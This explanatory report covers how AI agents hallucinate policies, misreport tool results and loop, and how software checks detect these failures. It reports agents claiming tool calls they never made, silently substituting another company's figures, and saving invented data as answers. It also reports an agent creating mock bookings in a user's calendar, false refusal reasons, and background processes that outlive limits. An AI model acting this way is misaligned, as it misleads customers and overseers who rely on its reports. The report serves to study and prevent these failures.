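Whether a chatbot has hallucinated depends on what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as any statement that belongs to the source documents. By that definition, a chatbot that repeats an outdated refund page is not hallucinating, even though it misleads the customer.

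Models often invent references to books and articles, even though these works are usually mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues say the number of facts that appear only once in the training data does not explain these errors well, and suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing such records. The same may be true of company policies, where a single changed number or exception makes the answer wrong. If so, it would be safer to keep the policies outside the model and supply the relevant text with each question.

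### Giving the agent the policy text

Retrieval-augmented generation finds relevant passages in the company's policies and adds them to the context window. Kalai and colleagues agree that this reduces hallucination. But the search may return the wrong passage, the policies may contain nothing relevant, and the model may ignore the right passage even when it is retrieved.

A search can return the wrong passage because text that resembles the question may not contain the rule that applies. If a modern agent received Moffatt's question, its search might find general instructions for claiming a refund within 90 days but miss the page that rules out bereavement claims after travel. The agent could then summarise the general instructions accurately and still give Moffatt a false answer. To prevent this, the company could store each exception with the rule it limits, so that the search returns both.

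Cursor's case is different because no passage could have explained the logouts. Many search systems return the closest matches even when none is close. The agent might have received a page about account security and turned it into a security rule. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that learned to guess may still guess when a search fails. A company can have its software pass the question to a person when no passage matches well enough, but if it sets the threshold for a match too high, staff will receive many questions that the agent could have answered.

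Even with the right passage in its context window, a model may follow a rule that was more common in its training data, or grant an exception to a customer who insists on one. As a safeguard, businesses can require the model to quote the sentence it relies on and use software to check that the sentence appears in the current policy. Sam's answer would have failed this check because there was no device rule to quote. But the check would not catch an agent quoting a real rule that doesn't apply to the customer's case.

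A trace that includes the retrieved passages shows which of these failures occurred. If the correct rule is missing from those passages, a better model won't fix the problem, because it still won't have the rule. If the rule is there but the answer contradicts it, improving the search won't help.

Air Canada's webpage and its chatbot gave different rules, which can easily happen when a company maintains the same policy in two places. Drawing both from one document would prevent this, though any mistake in that document would appear in both.

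### How often models invent answers

The share of false answers depends heavily on the test. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, published in July 2026, tested 57 models on about 200 species of microbe that do not exist. The prompt allowed the models to answer "NA" for an unknown species. The models answered "NA" in 66% of about 11,400 responses and invented a classification in 34%. The hallucination rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta.

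GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5% of the invented microbe species, but it gave a wrong answer to 44% of the factual questions in the safeguard test. These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A model can get a factual question wrong by misremembering the answer, but it would score 100% on the invented species if it always answered "NA", even if it knew no biology.

Both tests include models that companies have since replaced, and neither covers company policy. A support agent with the right document should do better than a model answering factual questions without one. But an agent that reliably rejects invented microbes may still accept a customer's mistaken belief about a refund, because the question may make the false rule seem plausible.

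### Testing whether agents follow policy

The τ-bench benchmarks, which began with the shop and airline tasks of Yao and colleagues, test whether agents can follow a policy they are given. τ²-bench, released in 2025, adds technical support for mobile phones. In these tasks, the customer has tools that the agent can't use, so the agent has to guide the customer through some of the steps. This is similar to the Cursor case, because the customer reports a fault and the agent has to help find its cause.

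According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), a τ²-bench task requires the agent either to make a correct change or to refuse a request that the policy forbids. To pass, the agent must leave the database in the right state and meet plain-language conditions about the conversation. For example, the agent might have to tell the customer why it can't cancel a ticket.

Flaws in these benchmarks can distort their scores. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that even after revisions, the original still contains tasks that are impossible or have more than one correct result, and that the way it combines scores overestimates some models. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) notes that a small ambiguity in a policy rule can determine whether an agent passes. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore come from faulty tasks.

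*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) identifies a related problem in the newer τ³-Bench. The benchmark's designers write the database separately from the task descriptions, so the correct behaviour may depend on a record the description doesn't mention. A reviewer who reads only the description could wrongly conclude that the expected answer is a mistake.

A more basic problem is that the test can miss invented policies. An agent could correctly refuse a refund but justify the refusal with a rule that doesn't exist. The database would be in the right state, so the agent would pass unless one of the written conditions covered its explanation. Moffatt's question required no database change, so the false answer was the entire error.

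Newer tests examine more of the agent's actions. *CXBench* (2026) scores the process separately from the outcome. A model judges the conversation, and software checks whether the agent took its steps in the right order and was authorized to take them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) checks τ-bench runs for violations such as refunding more than the customer paid or opening an account for someone who has given only a name. Both can catch an agent that reaches the right result improperly, but detecting a false explanation requires a separate check against the policy text.

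A company can test whether its agent invents policies by asking it about rules that don't exist, just as the microbe researchers asked about nonexistent species. For example, Cursor could ask its agent, "Why does my subscription only work on one device?" The agent fails if it gives reasons for the limit. The test should also include questions about real rules, because otherwise an agent could pass by denying that any rule exists.

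## Agents that misreported what their tools returned

An agent can receive the data it asked for and still report it wrongly. One travel company's agent retrieved correct flight data but changed it while writing the answer for the customer. Other agents have described the results of searches they never ran. Researchers call such errors tool hallucinations. Many leave a mismatch between the agent's answer and the trace, which software can look for.

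### Flight data that changed in the answer

Hoang, in *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (2026), studied a travel agent already in commercial use. For 50 queries, Hoang stored the flight lists that real search services returned. Hoang then gave the agent each list with a fixed instruction to present it, so the agent did not have to search for flights or choose among them.

Each query ran under four conditions. In three, the model wrote out the flights itself, either as an ordinary table, as JSON (a text format for structured data), or as JSON that had to follow a schema (a fixed list of fields and their types). In the fourth, the company's code sent the flights directly to the customer's screen.

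The model got 87% to 89% of the fields right on average when it wrote out the flights, with no meaningful difference between the three formats. Code delivered every field correctly, which the design guarantees because nothing rewrites the data. Code delivery also took about a quarter as long as having the model write a table.

The errors included wrong times, abbreviated names and missing rows, and none triggered an error message. A language model reproduces a table by generating it again token by token, rather than copying it as a spreadsheet does, and it predicts each token from everything in its context window. The correct departure time is usually the most likely continuation, but the time from a neighbouring row is also plausible. *TravelPlanner* (2024), an early test of travel planning, reports a similar error, in which agents gave the same flight number for the outward and return journeys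 although they had the right data.

Hoang's scoring gives an answer zero if it has the wrong number of rows, however accurate the rest is, so the averages do not mean that a typical answer had one wrong field in eight or nine. If six answers out of 50 each dropped a row and the other 44 were perfect, the average would be 88%. On the largest flight lists, the model-written answers sometimes lost rows or broke off when the connection reached its limit. Only the schema format avoided these failures, and it took 1.5 times as long.

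Customers usually ask several questions about the same results, so Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, tested conversations in which the customer narrows a list of flights, for example to afternoon departures. In one version of the agent, the flights were in the context window and the model wrote a new table at every turn. In the other, the software kept the flights in its own storage, the model only translated the request into filter settings, and code selected and displayed the rows. Over 24 scripted conversations, each run three times, the model-written tables were completely correct in 45.7% of turns and the code-delivered tables in 92.3%.

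Most of the difference came from long tables. Hoang gave the agent the first 5, 10 or more rows of the same flight list and asked the same question each time. The model-written answer was right in 83% of runs with five rows and 6% of runs with 100. Code delivery made no errors in 93 runs. In one conversation, the model showed 55 of 74 flights. When the customer then asked for the afternoon flights, the model used its own incomplete table and returned 45 flights instead of 11.

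A stronger model can handle longer tables but still makes mistakes. GPT-4o mini broke down at under 10 rows, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the main test, at between 50 and 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro still got half its answers right at 198 rows. Across all the conversations, using Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the model-written score to 72%, at five times the cost per turn.

In 22 of the 26 turns where code delivery failed, the model chose the wrong filter settings, so the customer got real flights but the wrong selection. Hoang works for the company that runs the agent, and the conversations were scripted, so the overall scores may not match those from conversations with real customers. The effect of table size is more likely to apply elsewhere, because it appeared in all four models and on all six routes.

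### Kinds of tool hallucination

An agent can make a mistake when it picks a tool, fills in the call, or reports the result. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025), *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) and *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) add examples to Hoang's.

| Kind | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that does not exist | A model without tools makes up a get_current_time function and its output | Yin and colleagues |
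| The wrong tool | A model tries to open a local spreadsheet file with a tool for fetching web pages | Roig |
| An invented argument | A model asks to run a program file, analyze.py, that nobody has written | Roig |
| A call claimed but never made | An airline agent says it checked availability and found flight HAT385 for $20 more, without searching | *Beyond Task Completion* |
| A result altered | The travel agent shows 55 of 74 flights | Hoang |

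The purchasing script that an office shop's agent described to Backlund belongs in the first row. An agent can also mislead by leaving out part of a result. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, counts it as misrepresentation if an agent omits a cancellation fee that the tool returned.

In *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) sort errors into five types by the step at which they occur: reasoning (making a plan), execution (turning the plan into an action), perception (observing the result), memorization (storing it) and communication (passing it to other agents). Calling a nonexistent tool, choosing the wrong tool and inventing an argument are all execution errors. Altering a tool's result is a perception error if the model misread the data and an execution error if it miswrote them, because the survey counts writing text as an action. It is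 often impossible to tell from the trace which happened.

The travel agent's second answer, which started from its own list of 55 flights, is closest to a memorization error. A communication error could occur if one agent searched for flights and retyped them for another. Deciding to add up a long spreadsheet by eye is a reasoning error. Flight HAT385 is harder to classify because the agent skipped the search, so there was no result to misread. The survey's categories also cover errors outside tool use, such as misunderstanding a vague request.

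How often agents claim calls they never made depends heavily on the software that runs them. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The rate of such claims ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model, and these counts probably miss about a third of cases. Many models wrote a tool call and a final answer together, without waiting for the result. The software accepted the final answer and ended the run without making the call, so the result the model reported was only its prediction of what the tool would return.

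This error accounted for 462 of the 469 runs in which the commercial models made no call. Qwen2.5-14B made a call in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its built-in format for tool calls. Developers can prevent the error by stopping the model's output as soon as it writes a call.

Newer models rarely invent data when a tool gives them a short, clear answer. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models with tools whose answers contradicted what the models were likely to remember. Across the models, 0.1% to 2.4% of responses added invented data. Failing to call the tool at all was much more common, at 12% to 29%.

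### Acting before checking

Roig read 900 traces by hand to find out how agents fail at office tasks. They came from IBM's Granite 4 Small, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, with 30 randomly chosen runs of each model on each of ten tasks from the KAMI benchmark. Grouping the tasks by type gives these numbers of successful runs:

| Task type | Granite 4 Small | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3.1 |
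|---|---|---|---|
| Creating files and folders | 58 of 60 | 59 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Extracting lines of text | 48 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Analysing spreadsheet data | 3 of 90 | 45 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Querying a database | 37 of 90 | 60 of 90 | 64 of 90 |

Granite failed at spreadsheets mainly because it read the files and estimated the totals instead of running code to calculate them. In one run it wrote 305,460 when the answer was 920,968. In others it created a database, filled it with a few rows of made-up data and answered from those.

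In the database tasks, Granite usually guessed table names before looking them up. It would query a table called "orders" when the real name was "enterprise_orders". The database returned an error, and in the successful runs Granite then looked up the correct names. Telling it to examine the database's structure first raised its success on one task from 13 of 30 runs to all 30.

Wrong guesses about the contents of a table were harder to correct. Granite sometimes filtered for a region called "SW" without checking which region codes the table used. The query was valid but matched nothing, so it returned 0, which Granite reported as the answer. On one task, DeepSeek V3.1 looked up the valid codes first in 27 of 30 runs and succeeded in all of them.

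When a question named a company that was missing from the database, the right answer was 0. In some runs DeepSeek found that the company was missing, but then picked another with a similar name and reported that company's figures. In others it dropped the company filter and counted every company's orders. Its reasoning often mentioned the substitution, but anyone who opened only the results file would see an ordinary number. Roig attributes this behavior to training that rewards helpfulness.

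A hint raised DeepSeek's success on this task from 53% to 88%, over 240 runs with each version. The hint was to examine the structure first and to answer 0 if the company was missing, so the effects of the two instructions can't be separated. Part of the original problem was that the task included no instructions for handling a missing company.

Some agents filled gaps with data they knew was made up. After failing to fix its code, Llama 4 Maverick wrote "Let's say" there were 100 customers with an average age of 35.5, and saved those figures as its answer. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that could not open a flight-booking site. The agent correctly concluded that it was in a test, and decided to create mock reservation details and put the flights in the user's calendar. A real booking site can fail in the same way.

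### Failed lookups that look successful

The false table name and the false region code led to different outcomes because only one produced an error message. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this difference directly in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They required Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool for a value such as an account balance, and made the tool return nothing usable. The main analysis covered 688 questions and eight kinds of failure.

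With a typical business prompt, the model never misreported the outcome when the tool's response was marked as an error. When the response was marked "ok" but the value was missing, damaged or out of date, the model misreported it in 3.5% to 45.3% of cases, depending on the kind of failure. The overall rate was 14.1%, including refusals that gave a false reason, such as a policy against sharing balances.

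The fabrication rate was highest for values that the tool had replaced with "[REDACTED]". Sethi and colleagues count a model as fabricating when it repeats such a placeholder as the answer, for example by telling a customer that the balance is "#Zx!!". A customer would notice this but could not tell that a balance of $4,182.30 was invented, so the overall rate probably overstates how often customers would be misled.

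Adding one sentence to the prompt reduced the rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. The sentence required the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. Software can also read this label and withhold the answer after a failure. A company should also test the sentence on successful lookups to make sure the agent does not always write "FAILED".

Changing the tool may be more reliable than changing the prompt. A tool that finds no usable value can return an error instead of "ok". A database tool can respond to an unknown region code with a list of valid ones, which would give an agent like Granite the same chance to recover as it had after using a wrong table name.

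### Whether training for reasoning makes it worse

Further training can make agents much better at using tools. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 92.2% on the full KAMI benchmark, while the older V3, which has the same architecture, scored 59.4%. Agents in KAMI always have a tool that can do the job. Yin and colleagues examined what happens when agents have no such tool.

Researchers wrote questions covering 296 tools, each of which a model could answer only with a particular tool, and then withheld that tool. The model had either no tools or one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to say that it could not answer. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on tasks that required tools, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. They also tried two remedies on the model trained to reason.

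| Version of the model | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool | Score on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Same, told not to use missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Same, further trained to prefer honest answers | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

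Hallucination also rose when the reinforcement learning used only maths problems, so the model had not simply learned to call tools too readily. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is associated more with the reasoning step than with reinforcement learning in general. However, the version with written reasoning also learned the tool tasks much better, so its higher hallucination rate could partly reflect how much training had changed it, regardless of the reasoning.

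Switching reasoning on and off in the same model gives a cleaner comparison. In Qwen3-8B, reasoning raised the hallucination rate from 4.1% to 5.4% with no tool and from 36.2% to 56.8% with an irrelevant tool. In Qwen3-32B, the respective increases were from 5.1% to 8.8% and from 46.6% to 50.7%. Only the increase for Qwen3-8B with an irrelevant tool was large. Other differences between models can matter more than reasoning. With no tool, Qwen3-8B with reasoning hallucinated far less than the older Qwen2.5-7B without it (5.4% against 34.8%), though with an irrelevant tool the two were about level (56.8% and 54.7%).

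The test's wording may also have encouraged hallucination. Questions in the no-tool test named a tool for the model to use, which implied that the tool existed. In the test with an irrelevant tool, the prompt for reasoning models included an instruction to think and then call a function.

Two newer papers give mixed evidence on whether reasoning increases hallucination, though neither result concerns tools. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models beyond the limits of their knowledge, also finds more hallucination in reasoning models. But giving a model more room to reason did not raise the rate, and one model did better at a medium reasoning setting than at a low one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) reports that reasoning sometimes overturned a correct answer to a factual question.

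Soni's test does concern tools, and reasoning models did well on it. Grok-4-1-Fast-Reasoning came second of 19. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, invented data in 1.9% of tasks, compared with 0.8% for Qwen2.5-32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size. The difference is about eight tasks in 750, and QwQ-32B ignored tool results slightly less often. However, the necessary tool was always available in Soni's test, unlike in the situation where Yin and colleagues found the largest increases.

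The rest of a model's training may explain some of the disagreement. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that combining reinforcement learning with training on example answers can reduce hallucination, while either method alone tends to increase it. Yin and colleagues added only reinforcement learning to a finished model. Their result is a good reason to test any newly trained agent with its tools removed, but it does not show that every reasoning model is less reliable.

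### Checks and what they miss

Before a tool runs, software can check the call against a schema. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) distinguishes four errors in tool calls: the wrong tool, an empty argument, a wrong argument name and a wrong argument value. A schema check catches the empty argument and the wrong name. It misses a well-formed call to the wrong tool, or a search for Manchester when the customer asked about London.

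Gurram measured the damage from such values by replacing one argument in an agent's first tool call with a plausible wrong one. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52% to 75%. Where the altered call ran without an error, the share rose from 26% to 71%. The agents could have noticed that the result was for the wrong city or patient, but they rarely repeated the call correctly. When a panel of language models graded the same runs, the measured increase was only 2.5 percentage points, because the task descriptions used for grading did not include the correct values.

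Having code copy the data, as in Hoang's design, prevents retyping errors in whatever the code displays. But agents also write their own sentences, such as "the cheapest flight leaves at 9:40". Developers can have the model write a placeholder for the time and let code fill it in from the stored record, though the model can still choose the wrong record.

When the model does write the text, software can compare it with the log of tool calls. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that creates a signed record of each call, including the number of results and the main facts. The model cannot forge this record because it does not have the signing key. In a test with planted errors, the system detected 94% of invented calls, 89% of altered facts and 88% of wrong counts. It raised false alarms on 4% of correct answers.

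Those false alarms matter more in practice than in the test, where two thirds of the answers contained errors. If 5% of an agent's answers contained an error and 87% of those were detected, nearly half of the flagged answers would be correct. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six kinds of error were equally common and their rates average 87%. Real errors may also be subtler than planted ones.

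Crudely comparing an agent's answers with its tool results can be worse than not comparing them at all. One of Gurram's checks withheld any answer containing a number missing from the tool results. Only 24% of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with 56% of all answers, partly because it treated list numbers and parts of dates as unsupported figures.

Comparing the answer with the log also can't detect when an agent looks up the wrong thing and reports the result correctly. When DeepSeek substituted a similar company for the one requested, it ran a real query, so an accurate report of the result would match the log. To catch this error, software has to compare the company name in the query with the one in the request.

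## Agents that repeated the same action without progress

An agent can repeat itself indefinitely because its program sets no limit, or because the model keeps choosing an action that does not work. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 open-source agent projects for missing limits and confirmed 68 faults in 47 of the projects. Loops that come from the model's choices are common in tests of running agents, but a code search can't find them.

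### Missing limits in the code

Hou and colleagues define an infinite agentic loop as an agent's cycle of model and tool calls with nothing in the program to guarantee that it will end. They found one in an open-source virtual assistant from NVIDIA. When the model returns an empty reply, the program adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. The program doesn't limit the number of retries, so if the replies stay empty, it keeps calling the model with an ever longer conversation.

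Their scanner reads a project's Python files without running them. It lists the parts that matter for repetition, such as retries, model calls, tool calls, growing message histories, exits and limits. Many agents use frameworks, which are ready-made libraries that call a developer's tools internally, so the scanner also has rules for how eight popular frameworks behave. It then connects the parts in a graph that shows which can lead to which. A path that returns to its starting point is a possible loop. The scanner reports the path if it includes something costly or a growing history, and no effective limit covers it.

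An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit, because the model may never produce that output. A limit can also be in the wrong place. Suppose a program stops its agent after 20 steps, has another model judge the result, and restarts the agent until the judge approves. The program limits the steps in each attempt but not the number of attempts.

The scanner found 340 possible loops in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 filtered out most of them, and the researchers checked the remaining 74 by hand. Six had limits that the scanner had missed. Of the 68 confirmed faults, 17 were retries without a cap, 16 were unlimited rounds of tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns.

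The affected projects make up 0.7% of the sample, but the true share is probably higher. Two other AI-based searches found seven faults that the scanner had missed, and when the researchers repeated the GPT-5.5 step twice, it kept only 64 of the 68 confirmed faults the first time and 60 the second. The researchers reviewed the code without running it, so the study shows that these programs can loop forever but not how often they do. A project needed only one star on GitHub to qualify, so the 0.7% figure may not apply to commercial products.

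Hou and colleagues deliberately left out loops that can't be detected from the code. For example, the refund agent may receive "payment not found" and send the same call again. If its program stops after 50 steps, the scanner reports nothing, but the agent can still waste nearly all 50 on the same refund. The code is the same whether the model repeats the call or looks up the right card, so only the trace shows which one happened.

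### Why models repeat themselves

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool found the next unvisited server, and another marked a server as visited. The agent searched and got the server at row 3, column 0. It then ran the same search twice more without marking that server, so the tool could only return the same answer.

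In 2019, before agents were common, Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable each time a language model repeats it. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Xu and co-authors (2022) showed that such loops reinforce themselves and are hard to escape. Since a model continues the text before it, a sentence that has already appeared ten times is quite likely to appear again. This may explain why the o3-mini run in Vending-Bench produced nearly the same sentence for about 1,300 messages, since its context window would have contained little else.

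Newer models have largely overcome this problem in ordinary text, but *Agents of Chaos* notes that it returns in other forms when models reason. It cites a 2025 paper by Pipis and co-authors, which attributes some loops to models favoring easy steps over harder ones that would make progress. Duan and co-authors (2026) instead describe circular reasoning in which the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier text, keeps returning to the same material.

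Chen and colleagues found that the record of a single earlier tool call made a model less likely to repeat that call. They took 300 points from runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and sampled its next action with and without the record of its latest call. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and in 48.8% without it. A record that includes the result shows that the step is already done.

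This protection weakens as the run continues. At 150 points where the agent had looped, the chance of a repeat rose from 4.9% right after the original call to 16.5% by the time the loop occurred. One record may therefore make a repeat less likely, while a long series of identical calls makes it more likely. The experiment can't confirm this because it removed only one record and did not vary the number of repeats.

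*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested agents whose histories already contained a series of repeated actions. It froze each run at that point and asked the model for its next step. A judge model found that GPT-4o clearly failed to respond to the situation in 35% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 33% and Llama 3.1 70B in 59%. These models are now old, and the judge agreed with human reviewers only about 76% of the time. The test measures how well models recover from repetition, but it can't show whether the repetition caused the next mistake because it had no version with the repeats removed.

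There is stronger evidence that forgetting causes loops. When Chen and colleagues' software summarised older history to save space, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with a loop rose from 29.0% to 57.3%. For Google's much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share nearly tripled. But forgetting does not explain every loop, because with summaries, a quarter of Qwen3-8B's runs still repeated a call that was in the context window word for word. Adding a list of past actions to the summary did not help, as 62.7% of those runs looped.

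### Errors that give no reason to change

A failed action often changes nothing, so the agent receives the same observation as before, with no new information to suggest a different action. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) offer this as one reason for the loops they saw in a mechanical puzzle. The puzzle has four moving parts, some of which block others, and the agent must work out the order in which to move them.

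In a simulated version of the puzzle, researchers sometimes told GPT-4o the opposite of what its action had done. With accurate reports, it solved the puzzle in 23% of trials, and about 80% of trials contained a repeated sequence of three or more actions. When 40% of the reports were false, these loops were about 26% less common and the success rate was nearly three times as high. With even more false reports, performance fell.

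The false reports may have helped by breaking up the repetition. But Zenkri and Brock show only a correlation, and trial length could explain part of it. If a trial ends when the agent solves the puzzle, a successful trial has fewer steps in which a sequence can repeat. Anything that raised the success rate would then also appear to reduce loops.

To keep its agent from looping, a business can add accurate information that changes after each failure, such as "this is the third failed refund to this card". This gives the model a new observation even though the order has not changed. The business should not give the agent false stock figures for the same purpose.

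Overconfidence in an action may also lead a model to repeat it after it fails. *TIDE* (2026) links loops to this overconfidence and reports that agents that loop more improve less during a task. In its example, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a loop rate of 32% in FrozenLake, a simple game about crossing an icy grid without falling through.

### How often agents loop

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test in which AI safety institutes and other public bodies from several countries measured loops. In the cybersecurity part of the test, two unnamed models tried to find hidden strings of text by breaking into practice systems. Model F made the same call with the same arguments at least three times in a row in 12.4% of its attempts, and Model E did so in 28.9%.

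The two models differed even more in how often they repeated their written reasoning. An attempt counted as stagnant if two consecutive pieces of reasoning were more than 75% similar in wording. This happened in 3.6% of Model F's attempts and 55.3% of Model E's. One agent wrote twice, in identical words, that it was giving up, but remained stuck.

Even so, Model E solved more tasks than Model F with the standard prompt, by 67.5% to 56.5% on the easier benchmark and by a slight margin on the harder one. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts and Model E in less than 10%, so some of Model E's repetition may have come from its persistence. However, doubling Model E's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely changed its success rate. Faults in the test itself, such as missing internet access, may also have caused some of the repeated calls.

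Loop rates from different studies are hard to compare because each uses its own definition:

| Study | What counts as a loop | Runs with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Seah and colleagues | The same call three times in a row | 12.4% (Model F), 28.9% (Model E) |
| Chen and colleagues, full history kept | The same call with the same result at any earlier point | 26.0% (Qwen3-32B) to 44.0% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
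| Zenkri and Brock, accurate reports | The same sequence of three or more actions at least twice | About 80% (GPT-4o) |

Groups of agents can loop too. MAST, a 2025 classification of multi-agent system failures by Cemri and co-authors, includes repeated steps as a category. According to *Agents of Chaos*, Cemri and co-authors also found circular exchanges across seven multi-agent frameworks. *Agents of Chaos* reports conversational loops among its own agents, which had email and chat accounts. The all-night conversations between Claudius and Seymour Cash were also conversational loops.

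Across six Qwen3 and Gemini models, Chen and colleagues found an average failure rate of 59.5% in runs with a loop and 33.4% in runs without one. The loops may not have caused the failures, because a hard task can lead to both.

They also tried to train models to stop looping. They treated each repeated call as a bad example and the agent's next non-repeating action as a good one, then trained the model to prefer the good one. This cut the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with a loop from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%, so it would apparently have failed most of the tasks it looped on anyway. For the larger Qwen3-32B, loops fell from 38.5% to 12.9% of runs and success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, so looping had probably caused some of its failures.

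### A simple loop detector

Software can compare each tool call with recent ones and stop the agent when it finds a repeat. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, treats an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. A shop might use a simpler rule and stop its agent after three consecutive calls with the same tool and arguments. The rule would handle these invented cases differently:

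| Three calls in a row | Result each time | What the rule does | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund the same order to the same card | "Payment not found" | Stops the agent | Stop the agent |
| Search for "return postage cost", "who pays for return shipping" and "fee for sending an item back" | No matches | Lets it continue | Step in |
| Check the delivery status of one order, an hour apart | "In transit" | Stops the agent | Let it continue |

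The searches are paraphrases of one question, so their arguments never match. The delivery checks are identical, but the parcel can move between them. This repeated checking, called polling, is often the only way to learn that something has changed.

Comparing results as well as arguments solves some of these problems. An agent that looks up an order, issues a refund and looks up the order again makes the same call twice but gets different results, so a detector that requires identical results doesn't stop it. The detector would still stop the delivery checks, because the status stays "in transit" until the parcel arrives. A better solution is a tool that notifies the agent when the status changes, so that the agent doesn't need to poll.

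A detector could catch slightly varied searches by looking for similar calls instead of identical ones, but this would cause many false alarms. Chen and colleagues found near-duplicate calls in about three quarters of Qwen3-8B's runs. When the full history was available, these calls were more common in the tasks it solved than in those it failed. Trying a slightly different search is often sensible, so a similar call is a reason to warn the agent or count the attempt, but not to end the run.

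Comparing an agent's tool calls cannot catch every unproductive run. An agent acting on a false belief, like the one in Vending-Bench that kept threatening its supplier, can write a different email every day and still make no progress.

### What a loop costs

Long loops are expensive because the software normally resends the whole conversation at every turn. If the conversation starts at s tokens and grows by p tokens per turn, the total sent over n turns is:

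n × s + p × n(n − 1)/2

*Green SARC* (2026) uses the same model of a growing prompt to show that the cost of such a loop rises with the square of its length. For example, an agent that starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions and adds 1,000 per turn sends 5,000 tokens on the first turn, 6,000 on the second and 104,000 on the hundredth. Over the hundred turns it sends 500,000 + 4,950,000 = 5.45 million tokens, although the final conversation is only 104,000 tokens long.

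Most of the token use comes late in the run. The first ten turns use 95,000 tokens, less than 2% of the total, and the first 50 use about 1.5 million. Stopping the loop at turn 50 instead of turn 100 saves nearly three quarters of the tokens.

At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, a loop costs about $16 if it runs for 100 turns and about $245 if it runs for 400, which uses 81.8 million tokens. Roitman (2026) similarly warns in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that a runaway loop with no budget cap can cost hundreds of dollars in a night.

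Caching lowers this cost because the provider stores its processing of text that has not changed since the last call and charges less to reuse it. Roitman estimates that caching often covers 60–80% of each call's context. If it covered 70%, at a tenth of the normal price, the 100-turn loop would cost about $6 instead of $16. The number of tokens would still grow with the square of the number of turns.

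To slow that growth, the software has to send less text. According to *The Harness Effect* (2026), combining caching with summaries of old history and separate storage for long tool results makes growth roughly linear. But summaries make loops more common. In Chen and colleagues' test, they reduced Qwen3-8B's average use only from 24,300 to 23,900 tokens per task, because the agent took 15 steps instead of 12. A company that introduces summaries to save money should check the cost per task as well as per call.

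Repeating a search wastes only computing time, but an agent that repeats a purchase can also leave the business with stock it doesn't need, which may cost more than the tokens. Businesses can prevent duplicate orders by giving each intended purchase its own identifier and having the ordering system ignore any later request with the same one.

### Ways to stop a loop

Of the common remedies, only a step limit guarantees that a loop will end, because it does not depend on recognising the loop. But it also cuts off agents that are making slow progress. In the joint test, successful attempts with the standard prompt averaged 28 messages and failed ones 133. This suggests that a company could set the limit somewhat above the length of the longest successful runs, which would cut waste without losing many solvable tasks.

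A limit on an agent's activity needs to cover everything the agent can start, including retries and other agents. *Agents of Chaos* reports that agents given harmless requests started background processes with no stopping condition. Such a process can keep running after the agent has reached its step limit, so it needs its own time limit.

Checks for progress can act sooner, but their effect depends on what the software does next. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. In 71.3% of tasks, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made, about as often as without the blocker, and its success rate stayed at about 25%. Asking the stuck agent to reflect on its mistakes did not help either. The blocker reduces tool use and prevents repeated side effects, but this model rarely found a better action after the software refused the old one.

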